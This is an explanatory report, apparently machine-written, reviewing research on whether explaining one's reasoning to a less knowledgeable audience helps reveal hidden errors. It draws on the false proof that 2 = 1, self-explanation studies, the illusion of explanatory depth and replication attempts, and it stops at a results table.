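# Explaining to a less capable audience as a way of finding hidden errors

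## How explaining to someone who knows less could expose a mistake

Explaining work to someone who knows less about it is an informal way to check the work. Someone who has finished a calculation, a proof or a computer program goes through it for a listener who could not have produced it, and notices that a step is wrong. The listener may contribute nothing, and some programmers keep a rubber duck on their desk to explain their code to. The practice also interests AI researchers, who have trained language models to write solutions that weaker models can check.

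The *author*, here, is the person or model that produced the reasoning and now explains it. The *audience* is whoever or whatever the explanation is for, such as a novice, an imagined student, an object, a weaker model or a program that checks proofs. A *hidden error* is a flaw in the reasoning that the author has not noticed. The claim that explaining to a less capable audience exposes hidden errors involves two comparisons. The first is between explaining and not explaining, for instance rereading the work for the same length of time. The second is between a less capable audience and an equally capable one. An experiment can show that explaining exposes more errors than rereading without showing whether a beginner is a better audience than a colleague.

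In his 1805 essay *On the Gradual Construction of Thoughts During Speech*, the German writer Heinrich von Kleist advised a friend who was stuck on a problem to talk about it to the first acquaintance he met, who "need not have a sharp intellect". Kleist talked to his sister, who had not studied mathematics, yet when he mentioned an algebra problem to her he discovered things that hours of brooding might not have revealed. He would start a sentence with only a vague idea and then have to work out how to finish it. But Kleist was describing how people reach new ideas. He thought speaking did little for thoughts that were already finished, and most hidden errors are in finished thoughts. His essay therefore supports talking as a way to get unstuck more than as a way to check for errors.

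### Four results that are easy to confuse

People who report that explaining "works" may mean any of four things:

- The author learns more. After explaining how a pump works, say, the author does better on a test about pumps.
- The author becomes less confident, and now gives a lower rating to their own understanding of pumps.
- The author finds a specific error, and can point to the step and say what is wrong with it.
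- The audience finds the error, whether or not the author ever does.

An author can learn a good deal from explaining without finding a mistake elsewhere in the reasoning, and can also lose confidence in a sound proof. In *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls learning "generative" when people build a new way of representing something, and "corrective" when they recognize a flaw in the one they had. Her example of corrective learning from explanation is the illusion of explanatory depth: people believe they understand how a zipper works better than they do, until they try to explain it. But someone who cannot explain how a zipper works has found a gap in their understanding, and may hold no false belief about zippers. "Corrective" therefore covers both a drop in confidence and the discovery of an error, so an experiment that measures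 only confidence cannot replace one that counts errors.

### Thinking aloud, explaining and justifying

Psychologists also distinguish between several activities that people usually lump together as talking something through. *Thinking aloud* means saying one's thoughts as they come, without being asked for reasons. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that talking changes a person's thinking only when the instructions call for information the person would not otherwise attend to, which plain thinking aloud does not. In an example from *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998), a person thinking aloud while multiplying 24 by 36 says scraps such as "carry the 2" and "let's see", and hardly ever goes back to correct them. The experiments Ericsson and Simon reviewed found no systematic change in the sequence of people's thoughts when they thought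 aloud. When people had to describe and explain their thinking, their performance often did change, mostly for the better.

*Self-explanation* means explaining material to oneself, including why each step follows. *Instructional explaining* means explaining it to another person, real or imagined, who presumably knows less and may be unable to reply. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, reviewed experiments in which students taught a fictitious or absent classmate, often on video. The results were mixed, with some studies showing no benefit and a few showing harm. Teaching an absent classmate is a different activity from self-explanation, and Lachner, Jacob and Hoogerheide (2021), in *Learning by writing explanations*, tested which of the two helps students more.

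*Justifying an answer* means giving reasons for an answer one has already settled on in order to get it accepted, usually by someone who might doubt it. Those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer. Ericsson and Simon warned that people who must report on something they never attended to will infer it because they cannot remember it. An author can probably shift from instructional explaining to justifying within a few sentences without noticing, and much of the disagreement about whether explaining exposes errors is about which of the two the author is doing.

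### A false proof that 2 = 1

A well-known false proof shows where a hidden error can sit. Let a and b be equal numbers, neither of them zero.

1. a = b
2. a² = ab (multiply both sides by a)
3. a² − b² = ab − b² (subtract b² from both sides)
4. (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b) (factor both sides)
5. a + b = b (cancel the common factor)
6. 2b = b (replace a with b)
7. 2 = 1 (divide both sides by b)

Every line follows from the one before it except line 5, which divides both sides by a − b. Since a equals b, that is division by zero, which is undefined. With a = b = 1, line 4 is the true statement 2 × 0 = 1 × 0, but line 5 is 2 = 1.

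An author who describes line 5 as "cancel the common factor" is naming a routine that has worked hundreds of times before, and the name leaves out the condition under which it works. If the listener is new to algebra and doesn't know what cancelling is, the author has to spell it out: "divide both sides by a − b, which is valid only if a − b is not zero." That raises the question of whether a − b is zero, and line 1 shows that it is. The same condition holds for line 7, which divides by b, because b is not zero. Stating the condition therefore shows which of the two divisions is invalid, rather than only casting general doubt on the proof.

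Errors are harder to find in real work. The absurd conclusion here makes it obvious that something has gone wrong, but the same slip in a proof of a plausible theorem would not. The author must also already know the rule about zero, since the beginner cannot supply it. Even then, the author might explain cancelling by saying, "a − b multiplies both sides, so it makes no difference and we can drop it." A beginner would probably accept that, and the error would go unnoticed.

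Readers with the relevant training do miss errors in proofs. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for the theorem that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. Only one was a proof. The students tended to look at surface features, and Weber (2008) notes that their first judgements were no better than chance. Weber also describes a flawed proof in real analysis that he and Lara Alcock showed to thirteen mathematics majors. Six rejected it, but only two of them had a valid mathematical reason, and the other four hadn't found the error. All these students were reading other people's arguments, so the results show how easily readers miss a bad step but provide little evidence of how often explaining would catch it.

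### Why explaining might help

As the 2 = 1 proof illustrates, explaining makes the author state steps they had skipped. This is the mechanism people mention most. Selden and Selden point out that a check of a written proof is often much longer than the proof itself, because the reader has to fill in small proofs and calculations and recall definitions. An author who wrote the proof from memory of how such proofs usually go may never have done that work, and explaining it to a beginner can make them do it.

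Explaining also slows the author down. Lombrozo cites evidence that people who spend longer on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer are more likely to get them right. But if time is all that matters, slow rereading should work just as well without a listener, which is why the comparison with an equal period of rereading is important.

Speaking or writing for someone else also lets people compare what they meant with what they said or wrote. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who are explaining monitor whether their speech is understandable and correct it as they go, which people thinking aloud rarely do. They add that many scientists find writing the most effective way to develop their thinking, since they can criticize a thought once it is on paper, before any colleague sees it.

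Someone explaining a problem to another person has to use references the listener can follow, rather than the compact notes and private references they might use for themselves. Ericsson and Simon argue that this pushes people towards more orderly and rigorous ways of solving the problem, because those are easier to communicate. A person who switches to a cleaner method may therefore reach the right answer without ever learning that the old method was wrong.

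A listener who knows less might help expose a mistake by making the speaker explain more of the reasoning. Kleist observed that when a listener's glance shows that they have grasped a half-expressed thought, the speaker often need not express the other half. He welcomed this, but it can hide a mistake, because the flaw may be in the unspoken half and an expert colleague will signal understanding much sooner than a beginner.

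Finally, a live audience can ask questions. The undergraduates who began at chance in Selden and Selden's study improved, and Weber attributes this to the reflective questions that the interview prompted. The interviewers knew the mathematics, however. A novice who asks "why can you do that?" might have a similar effect, but the question would be less well targeted. With a rubber duck or an imagined student, the author has to think of every question.

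### Why it might not

The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty of imagining what someone who knows less would not follow. It works against the skipped-steps mechanism, since an author spells out only the steps that seem to need it. In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2023) had 131 participants answer 40 trivia questions, see the correct answers, and estimate what percentage of people would know each one without studying it. Over three rounds, the participants' own scores rose from 43% to 88%, and their average estimate for novices rose from 53% to 57%, although the true figure was 44%. They also got slightly worse at telling which questions novices would find hard, as the correlation between their estimates and the real difficulty fell from 0.55 to 0.49. This second problem is arguably worse for an explainer, because it affects where they slow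 down, not just how much they explain overall.

Warnings do not fix the problem, and in earlier studies rewards did not either. Tullis and Feder think that learning removes useful clues, because once the answers come easily, people can no longer tell from their own struggles which questions are difficult. They doubt that people simply rely too much on their own experience. If that is right, a real listener who looks puzzled gives the person explaining information that an imagined listener cannot. Applying this to chains of reasoning is an inference, though, since the evidence comes from trivia questions, which are very different.

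The wish to persuade is a separate obstacle to finding mistakes. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and a nuclear freeze. Some expected to justify their views to another participant, whose politics the experimenters described as liberal or conservative or left unstated. Some wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand and others afterwards. People who had not yet taken a stand and did not know the listener's views thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections. People who had already taken a stand put their effort into defending it, which Tetlock and his co-authors call "defensive bolstering". The experiment measured self-criticism rather than errors found, because political opinions can't be marked right or wrong.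 Still, an author explaining a finished proof looks much more like the people who had already taken a stand.

In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience. This complicates the idea of explaining to a novice. A beginner may be a safe person to admit a mistake to, but the author may also feel no need to satisfy them.

People seem able to see through their own bad arguments when they don't know the arguments are theirs. Lombrozo describes an experiment in which people evaluated arguments about reasoning problems, unaware that some were their own from earlier in the session. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time, and their valid ones less often. When people explain their reasoning to someone else, however, they know it is their own.

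### When an explanation is informative

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only if wrong answers are harder to explain convincingly. As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, and that authors explain right answers convincingly 95% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time.

| Explanation | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
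| Convincing | 85.5 | 4 | 4.5% |
| Unconvincing | 4.5 | 6 | 57% |
| All | 90 | 10 | 10% |

Wrong answers lead to unconvincing explanations 60% of the time, and right answers do so 5% of the time. A listener who starts out giving each answer a 10% chance of being wrong should therefore raise that to 57% after an unconvincing explanation and lower it to about 4.5% after a convincing one. The unconvincing explanation is stronger evidence because it multiplies the odds of an error by 12, while a convincing one cuts them by only a little more than half. Four in ten wrong answers still come with a convincing explanation and get through.

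Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and right and wrong answers both convince the listener 95% of the time. Then 9.5 of the 95 convincing answers are wrong, as are 0.5 of the 5 unconvincing ones. Both shares are 10%, the same as before the explanation, so the listener has learned nothing from it about whether an answer is right. If authors worked hardest on their weakest answers and made wrong ones convincing 99% of the time, a convincing explanation would be slight evidence that the answer was wrong, because 10.4% of convincing answers would be wrong, compared with 2.2% of unconvincing ones.

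Whether an explanation is convincing also depends on who judges it. An author who judges that their own explanation failed may then find the error, or the audience may find it while judging the explanation. A less capable audience could help the author find the error by making them spell out more steps, but that audience may miss the error because it is less able to tell whether the steps are sound.

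STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in effect relies on a gap of this kind. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* states that AI tools now let people produce papers on important problems without understanding them, and that such authors could probably not explain their results well. Every submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the paper to expert reviewers. The video is mainly a test of understanding, and STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbids authors to use it even to correct an error in the paper. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Applied to the 100 invented answers, a rule like that would reject 4.5 right ones along with the 6 wrong ones.

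## Experiments on explaining to oneself while learning

In most laboratory research on explaining, researchers ask some students to explain new material to themselves, then test all the students and compare their scores. Students who explain usually do better, which psychologists call the *self-explanation effect*. But the material is usually correct, and the tests measure what students learned, not whether they found mistakes in their own reasoning. The research is therefore good evidence that explaining helps people learn, but only indirect evidence that it helps them find hidden errors.

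### Eight physics students

The effect goes back to *Self-Explanations*, a 1989 study by the psychologist Michelene Chi and her colleagues. They recruited eight students who had never taken a college physics course. Over several weeks, the students worked through chapters of a physics textbook, then studied three worked examples about forces, involving a weight hanging from strings, a block on a slope and a pulley. After each line of an example, the researchers invited them to explain to themselves what they understood. The students then solved 19 problems without feedback.

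The researchers then compared the four students who did best on the problems, averaging 82%, with the four who did worst, averaging 46%. While studying the examples, the better solvers had given about 16 explanations of the physics per example, and the weaker solvers about 4. Both groups said about as much while solving problems, so the better solvers weren't just more talkative. The two groups also started with similar knowledge of Newton's laws. When the students stated the laws in their own words before the examples, both groups mentioned an average of 5.5 out of 12 component ideas. The better solvers' explanations then added three more ideas on average, and the weaker solvers' added almost none.

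The better solvers also noticed more often that they did not understand something, saying so about nine times per example, compared with about once for the weaker solvers. One line of the strings example is an instruction to treat the knot where the three strings meet as "the body", with no reason given. The choice matters because the knot is at rest, so the forces on it must add up to zero. Three of the four better solvers, but none of the weaker ones, said they did not follow this line. The better solvers' questions were also more specific. One wondered whether there would be acceleration due to gravity, whereas a weaker solver asked, "Well, what should you do here?"

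This is the study's most relevant finding for hidden errors, because noticing that a step makes no sense can lead someone to discover that it is wrong. However, the textbook's steps were right, and the students were trying to follow someone else's reasoning. It is also unclear whether explaining more led to better results, because the researchers sorted eight people by their results, and people who learn physics easily may simply explain more as they go.

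### Prompting students to explain

To test whether explaining itself helps, researchers have to make some people explain. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) gave 24 eighth-grade students a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen explained what each sentence meant after reading it. At 22 points, the experimenter also asked them what a part of the system, such as a chamber of the heart, was for. The other ten read the passage twice without prompts.

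The prompted students improved by 32 percentage points from the first test to the last on questions about the circulatory system, and the others improved by 22 points. On the hardest questions, which required ideas that the passage did not state, the prompted students gained 22.6 points and the others 12.5. Prompted students with low scores on a standard achievement test gained about as much as those with high scores.

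Chi and colleagues also worked out each student's *mental model*, or overall picture of where blood goes. Half the students began with a single-loop model, in which blood leaves the heart for the body and comes back. The correct model has two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. After reading, 8 of the 14 prompted students had the most accurate model, compared with 2 of the 9 unprompted students who had not started with it. The four students who gave the most explanations all ended with the most accurate model.

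But the two groups differed in more than explaining. The prompted students spent an average of 2 hours and 5 minutes on the passage, and the others spent 1 hour and 6 minutes, even though the researchers had meant the second reading to even out the time. The prompted students also had a listener, the experimenter, who asked things like "Can you explain that?" or "Flowing through what?" when an answer was vague. Some of the benefit may have come from those questions, but separating the effect of a listener from that of explaining takes experiments that vary who is listening.

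### Filling gaps and repairing a wrong model

Chi gives two reasons why explaining helps. One is that learners fill gaps in the text. The passage stated the function of only 11 of the 22 parts it described, so readers had to work out the rest. For instance, it said that the septum divides the heart lengthwise into two sides, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the body. One student explained that the septum is like a wall, there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". She inferred this by combining two sentences from the passage with what she already knew about walls.

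Learners also correct wrong beliefs. Before reading, one boy thought that blood went from the heart to the lungs and then straight to the rest of the body. After reading that blood returns from the lungs to the heart, he correctly explained that it has to go back to the heart before it goes anywhere else. But in the explanation that Chi and colleagues quote, he does not mention having believed anything different, so he may have corrected the error without noticing it.

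About a quarter of the students' explanations were wrong in both the physics study and the circulation study, but this did not seem to harm their learning. Chi and colleagues suggest that a wrong explanation may even help, because a student who has put a false belief into words can compare it with the sentences that follow. When a later sentence contradicts the explanation, the student has a chance to fix it.

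This account of how explaining exposes errors is plausible, but it depends on the later sentences being correct. A student reading a textbook keeps meeting true statements that can contradict a false belief. Someone explaining their own proof has only the proof and whatever else they know. If they explain a bad step wrongly, the next line may well agree with the explanation, because they wrote both. The repair that Chi describes would then work only if they remembered a conflicting fact, such as the rule against dividing by zero in the false proof that 2 = 1.

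Chi and colleagues also think that small, partial explanations correct more misunderstandings than complete ones do. In one of their examples, a student who had read about blood clots was asked how a cut heals, and he gave the textbook's answer that platelets form a scab. Asked for his own theory, he said that the cut blood vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it until it heals. Each account was complete, and he had learned the first without giving up the second. If Chi is right, an author who explains a proof line by line is more likely to find a contradiction than one who gives a polished summary of it. However, the evidence is a few examples, not an experiment comparing the two ways of explaining.

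People can also explain a wrong model without noticing its errors if the model is coherent. In the doctoral thesis *Inducing self-explanation*, Kiran Bisra (2020) notes that more than half of the students in the circulation study had coherent but flawed models. People with a patchy model often know that something is missing, but those with a coherent, flawed one may see nothing to fix because their wrong explanations can make sense to them.

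### How large the effect is

The same thesis reports a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that Bisra and four co-authors first published in 2018. It combines 69 comparisons with 5,917 participants. In each comparison, only some learners received prompts or instructions to explain material to themselves. On average, those learners scored a little over half a standard deviation higher than the others (g = 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the explaining group did better than about 71% of the other group.

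The effect varied with what the prompt asked learners to do:

| What the prompt asked for | Comparisons | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Define a concept or elaborate on its meaning | 13 | 0.87 |
| Explain part of the material, such as a paragraph | 12 | 0.68 |
| Give reasons for someone else's choice | 8 | 0.43 |
| Give reasons for a choice or decision | 20 | 0.42 |
| Explain one's own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 |

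The other 13 comparisons used mixed or rarer kinds of prompt. Only the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table remained statistically significant after Bisra corrected for multiple comparisons.

In the third row, Bisra's label "justify for another" means giving reasons for an answer that someone else chose, not explaining something to another person. The meta-analysis excluded treatments in which learners explained to another person, so the effect of 0.43 does not measure the value of an audience.

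The bottom row is arguably the most relevant to hidden errors, since asking people to explain their own planning or performance resembles asking them to review their work. It is also the weakest result. With only three comparisons, plausible values range from slightly below zero to 0.46, so these prompts may have had no effect or a fairly ordinary one.

A novice's questions are mostly general ones, such as "please explain that last part". In the meta-analysis, general prompts had an average effect of 0.68 and prompts about specific content 0.51, a difference that could be due to chance. Bisra then compared the two directly in an online experiment, randomly assigning 126 people to general prompts, specific prompts or no prompts while they read. The people given general prompts did best on short-answer questions about the text, but the groups did not differ in free recall. These results suggest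 that the person asking for an explanation may not need to know much about a text for the explainer to learn from it, but it is harder to say whether this also holds for finding a mistake.

### Is it explaining, or just more work?

Producing an explanation seems to help learners beyond the information it contains. Bisra found six comparisons in which learners who produced their own explanations did better than learners who received ready-made ones, by 0.35 of a standard deviation. The comparison with ready-made explanations is needed because learners who explain usually add information to the material, which could by itself give them an advantage over learners who don't. The finding matters for checking work, since an author explaining a proof to a beginner gets no new information from the listener.

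The average effect was smaller when the comparison group used another study technique (0.30) than when it did nothing beyond the basic task (0.67). Extra study time may also account for some of the effect. In the 16 comparisons where the learners who explained took longer, the average effect was 0.72. In the five where both groups took equally long, it was 0.41, still clearly above zero. The difference between those two figures could be due to chance, and 47 of the 69 comparisons did not report whether the times differed.

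In one experiment that Bisra describes, McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson made the comparison fairer by giving both groups useful work. Elementary school pupils either explained as they solved mathematics problems or spent the extra time solving more problems. The two groups did about the same on most measures, so explaining may be roughly as good as practice for learning mathematics. These experiments did not test whether explaining a finished calculation is a better way to check it than rereading it or doing it again.

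A separate meta-analysis, limited to mathematics, found that prompting students to explain had a small to moderate benefit on tests taken straight afterwards. The benefit was about the same whether or not the researchers had equalized study time, and larger when students had help in producing good explanations, through training or a structured format for their answers. There is much less evidence that explaining helps in ordinary classrooms or that the benefit lasts until a later test. It would matter little to someone checking a proof if the benefit faded later. The possible need for help is more of a concern, because programmers who explain their code to a rubber duck are rarely trained to explain it well.

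### Talking without giving reasons

In 2011 Fox, Ericsson and Best tested Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and explaining on a much larger scale, by pooling 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had essentially no relationship with performance (r = −0.03), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than people who worked in silence.

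Someone who works through the 2 = 1 proof saying "now I subtract b squared, now I factor, now I cancel" is thinking aloud, and this evidence suggests they would be no more accurate than if they had worked silently. Having to say why each step is allowed seems to help.

People who are explaining can easily slip from giving reasons into describing. All eight students in the physics study received the same invitation to explain, but about a third of the weaker solvers' explanations only put the diagram into words. One said that three forces acted on the strings, which the diagram already showed. Nearly all of the better solvers' explanations gave a reason for a step, a consequence of it or its purpose. An instruction to explain therefore doesn't guarantee that people will give reasons, and an audience that accepts descriptions won't make them do so.

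### Explaining answers that are wrong

Teachers can also ask students to explain why a wrong answer is wrong. The research on mathematics supports doing this with common misconceptions, in addition to asking students to explain correct answers. Explaining a wrong answer is closer to checking work than explaining a textbook is, because the student has to say what fails and why. But the student is told in advance that the answer is wrong. A student who is told that line 5 of the 2 = 1 proof is a mistake only has to work out what is wrong with cancelling a − b, while the proof's author first has to suspect line 5, which looks as routine as the lines around it.

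The physics students did correct their own mistakes, but they had the same kind of help, so they did not have to find the mistakes themselves. When they got a question wrong in the early chapters, the experimenters marked the answer and pointed them to the relevant part of the textbook. For calculations, the experimenters also gave them the correct final answer.

Later, while solving problems without feedback, the students sometimes turned back to a worked example to check a step or a result. In the problems that Chi and colleagues analysed for this, the better solvers did so about once per problem and the weaker ones about once in every five problems, a difference that was not statistically reliable in such a small group. The students were checking their own reasoning, but the researchers counted how often they checked, not how many mistakes they caught. A direct test would use people's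 own finished work, containing errors that the researchers know about and the people who wrote it don't. Some people would explain their work, others would reread theirs for the same length of time, and the researchers would count the errors each group found.

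## Experiments on how explaining lowers confidence in one's own understanding

In another group of experiments, people explain things they already think they understand, such as how a zipper works, and rate their understanding before and after. On average, they rate it lower afterwards. This is closer to an author going over finished work than studies of students explaining a textbook, since those students are mostly explaining someone else's reasoning. But the experiments measure confidence and do not count errors.

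### Rating, explaining and rating again

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced the method in 2002. They named the result the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of why some people are more prone to the illusion than others, describes the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
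2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, saying how each step causes the next.
4. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowing the mechanism.
5. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants rated the explained items again after writing their explanations, and again at the later stages. The first new rating is the most relevant to explaining something to a rubber duck or a beginner, because nobody has yet told the participants anything about the device. The question in step 4 is more like one a well-informed listener would ask. In a later version of the experiment, for example, people had to say how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber. In step 5, participants compare their answer with a correct one, which an author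 with an undiscovered mistake cannot do.

Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, repeated the first three steps with 51 students and ten of the original devices. The students explained five of the devices, and their average rating for those five fell from 4.23 to 3.54.

That average covers a wide range of reactions. After explaining a zipper, 65% of the students lowered their rating and 16% raised it. After explaining a flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and the change in the average could have been due to chance. Across all five devices, about half the ratings fell, a third stayed the same and a sixth rose. Some students whose ratings stayed the same or rose may have been right to be confident, but we can't tell from the study, because the researchers counted the causal links in each explanation without marking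 whether they were correct.

The drop in confidence after explaining is one of the more dependable results in this area. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated the illusion of explanatory depth for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. Feeling powerful made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion.

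### Knowing how to do something and knowing why it works

How much explaining lowers confidence depends on the kind of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion for devices and for natural phenomena such as tides. It was much weaker for facts, such as the names of capital cities, and for film plots, and it was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found that schoolchildren also showed the illusion for devices but not for procedures.

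A likely reason is that people can easily test themselves on facts and procedures. When asked whether they know the capital of Peru, they either come up with a name or don't, and if they cook pasta every week, they have plenty of evidence that they can do it. People can't tell as easily whether they could explain how a sewing machine works.

Proofs and programs contain both kinds of knowledge. Cancelling a common factor, as in the false proof that 2 = 1, is a procedure, so these results suggest that an author who only describes doing it will stay confident. Explaining why cancelling is allowed is more like explaining how a zipper works. However, nobody in these experiments explained a proof, so this is only an analogy.

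### What people think the question means

People may also lower their ratings because they read the question differently the second time. Someone who says they understand a zipper may mean that they know what it does and how to use it. After trying to describe how the slider acts on the teeth, they realize that the researchers meant the mechanism, so they answer a harder question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that everyday English doesn't clearly distinguish the two. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses short-range radio waves.

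In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) had 83 undergraduates rate their understanding of a zipper and a manual air pump before and after explaining them. For the first rating, some students received the original instruction to rate how well they understood each object, while others rated how well they understood its physical and mechanical workings. The more specific instruction made the fall in ratings considerably smaller for the zipper and eliminated it for the air pump. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that much of the illusion comes from people using one kind of knowledge for the first rating and another for the second.

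The researchers also tried to improve the explanations by first having some students name things similar to a zipper or a pump and say how they differed. They hoped this would bring the important parts of the mechanism to mind. The explanations remained shallow, and these students' ratings of their own understanding fell further than those of students who had only described what the object looked like. This was most noticeable for the zipper.

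If Silk-Eglit and Kurtz are right, some of the confidence that people lose was not a mistaken belief about mechanisms. A programmer who says "I understand this function" may mean that they know what it is for and when to call it, which can be true. If they then fail to explain its third line, they have learned that they know how to use the function but not fully how it works. That may be a good reason to check the line again, but the line may well be correct.

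### Explaining a policy and giving reasons for it

People who explain their own work usually believe it is right, so it matters whether a loss of confidence changes their conclusions. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) studied this with political opinions in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*. They asked 198 Americans about six policies, including a flat tax, a higher retirement age and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each person explained in detail how two of the policies would work. Participants' average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.82 before explaining to 3.45 afterward, on a seven-point scale.

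Their opinions also became slightly more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues measured how far each opinion was from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average fell from 1.41 to 1.28. People who had already stated an opinion might have felt obliged to sound less sure after giving a poor explanation, so the researchers had a second group state their opinions only after explaining. That group averaged 1.19, which was also lower than the first group's average before explaining.

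The second experiment's analysis included 47 people who explained, step by step, how the policies would work and 65 who listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Someone explaining cap and trade has to say how a limit on permits would lead companies to emit less, whereas someone giving reasons can say that polluters ought to pay. The people who explained the policies lowered their ratings of their own understanding, and their opinions became more moderate. Those who listed reasons lowered their ratings much less, and that drop came mainly from a few people who couldn't think of any reason. Their opinions did not change.

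In a third experiment, people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people with the strongest opinions, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained how the policy would work. Fernbach and colleagues think people can draw on values, hearsay and general principles when they list reasons, without knowing much about the policy.

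This is the difference between instructional explaining and justifying an answer, and it suggests that the wording of a request matters. Someone asked "Why do you think this proof is right?" may give reasons such as "the result agrees with the examples I tried" or "a colleague proved something similar", whereas someone asked "How does line 5 follow from line 4?" is asked for the mechanism.

Later research supports only some of these findings. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second and third experiments with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. As before, people who explained how a policy would work reported understanding it less well afterwards, but their opinions did not become more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio also confirmed an older finding that people who justify a belief they already hold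 come to hold it more strongly. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a second failed replication by Walker and colleagues (2023).

The effect may depend on the kind of issue. Sloman, who also worked on the 2013 study, reported with Vives in *Is political extremism supported by an illusion of understanding?* (2022) that the effect appeared for issues people judge by their consequences, but not for issues involving protected values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. This probably doesn't explain the failed replications, since close repetitions of the original experiments would have used the same policies, such as the flat tax.

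The fall in people's ratings of their own understanding has therefore held up better than the change in their opinions. People can admit that they understand a policy less well than they thought and still support it just as firmly. Similarly, an author might admit to being unsure how to explain a step in a proof and still believe the theorem. This can be reasonable, because people often have other grounds for a conclusion, but it means that losing confidence may not lead the author to check the step.

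### People who know the subject

Most of these experiments asked ordinary people about zippers and taxes, whereas this report concerns authors who know more than their audience. The closest evidence is from *The Curse of Expertise* (Fisher and Keil, 2016), which examined how well people with more expertise judge their ability to explain. Expertise made people more confident that they could explain a wide variety of things, but when they gave full explanations, the limits of their understanding surprised them. People with more education judged themselves accurately on some topics but overestimated how well they could explain topics from the field they had studied.

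Fisher and Keil attribute this to forgetting. People remember that they once knew a subject in detail, but do not realize how much they have forgotten. Experts make this mistake about their own knowledge, whereas the curse of knowledge is a mistake about what other people know.

The result is partly encouraging for explaining as a check, because these experts were surprised despite their skill. The philosophical paper *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may also overestimate how deeply they understand their own explanations, although the experiments it draws on tested ordinary people.

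Forgetting also limits what experts can find by explaining. Suppose the person who wrote the 2 = 1 proof learned to cancel common factors thirty years ago and has forgotten that the factor must not be zero. When they try to explain line 5, they may notice that they can't say why cancelling is allowed, which is useful because they can look it up. But explaining does not remind them of the condition, and they would have the same trouble with the valid division in line 7, so they would lose confidence in both steps. Similarly, a mathematician who has forgotten the proof of a well-known theorem would lose confidence in a correct use of it when trying to explain why it holds.

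Fisher and Keil's participants explained topics from their fields that they may not have thought about for years. Someone who finished a proof yesterday has had less time to forget it. They are more likely to have forgotten parts of the older results and routines that the proof relies on than parts of the new argument itself.

### Explaining one thing and losing confidence in others

The usual account of the illusion is that explaining reveals particular gaps. For example, someone tries to explain a zipper, finds that they don't know what the slider does, and lowers their rating for zippers. Meyers and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* by asking people to rate every item again at the end, whereas earlier researchers had usually asked them to rate again only the items they had explained.

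In Experiment 1, 240 people rated their understanding of a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person explained one of the six and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for the other five. Among those five, ratings fell about as much for devices that seemed similar to the explained one as for devices that did not.

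Meyers and colleagues noted that ratings in Experiment 1 might have fallen for reasons other than explaining. People often give higher ratings the first time they answer a question than the second, even if nothing happens in between. They may also think harder the second time, or take a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too generous. Experiment 1 had no group that rated twice without explaining, so it could not rule out these possibilities.

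Experiments 2 and 3 added a group that, instead of explaining anything, typed a description of a bedroom about as long as a typical explanation. Before the first rating, all participants in both experiments were told that "understanding" meant being able to describe how the thing works from the first step to the last, and how each step causes the next. Experiment 2 had 327 participants and used the same six devices. Experiment 3 had 264 participants and a wider mix of topics: a zipper, a speedometer, snow, earthquakes, the effect of legal immigration on the job market, and the effect of trade with China on ordinary Americans.

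The table shows how much the average rating changed, on the seven-point scale.

| Experiment | The topic people explained | The five topics they did not explain | All six topics, for people who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | no such group |
| 2 | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 3 | −0.21 | −0.42 | −0.15 |

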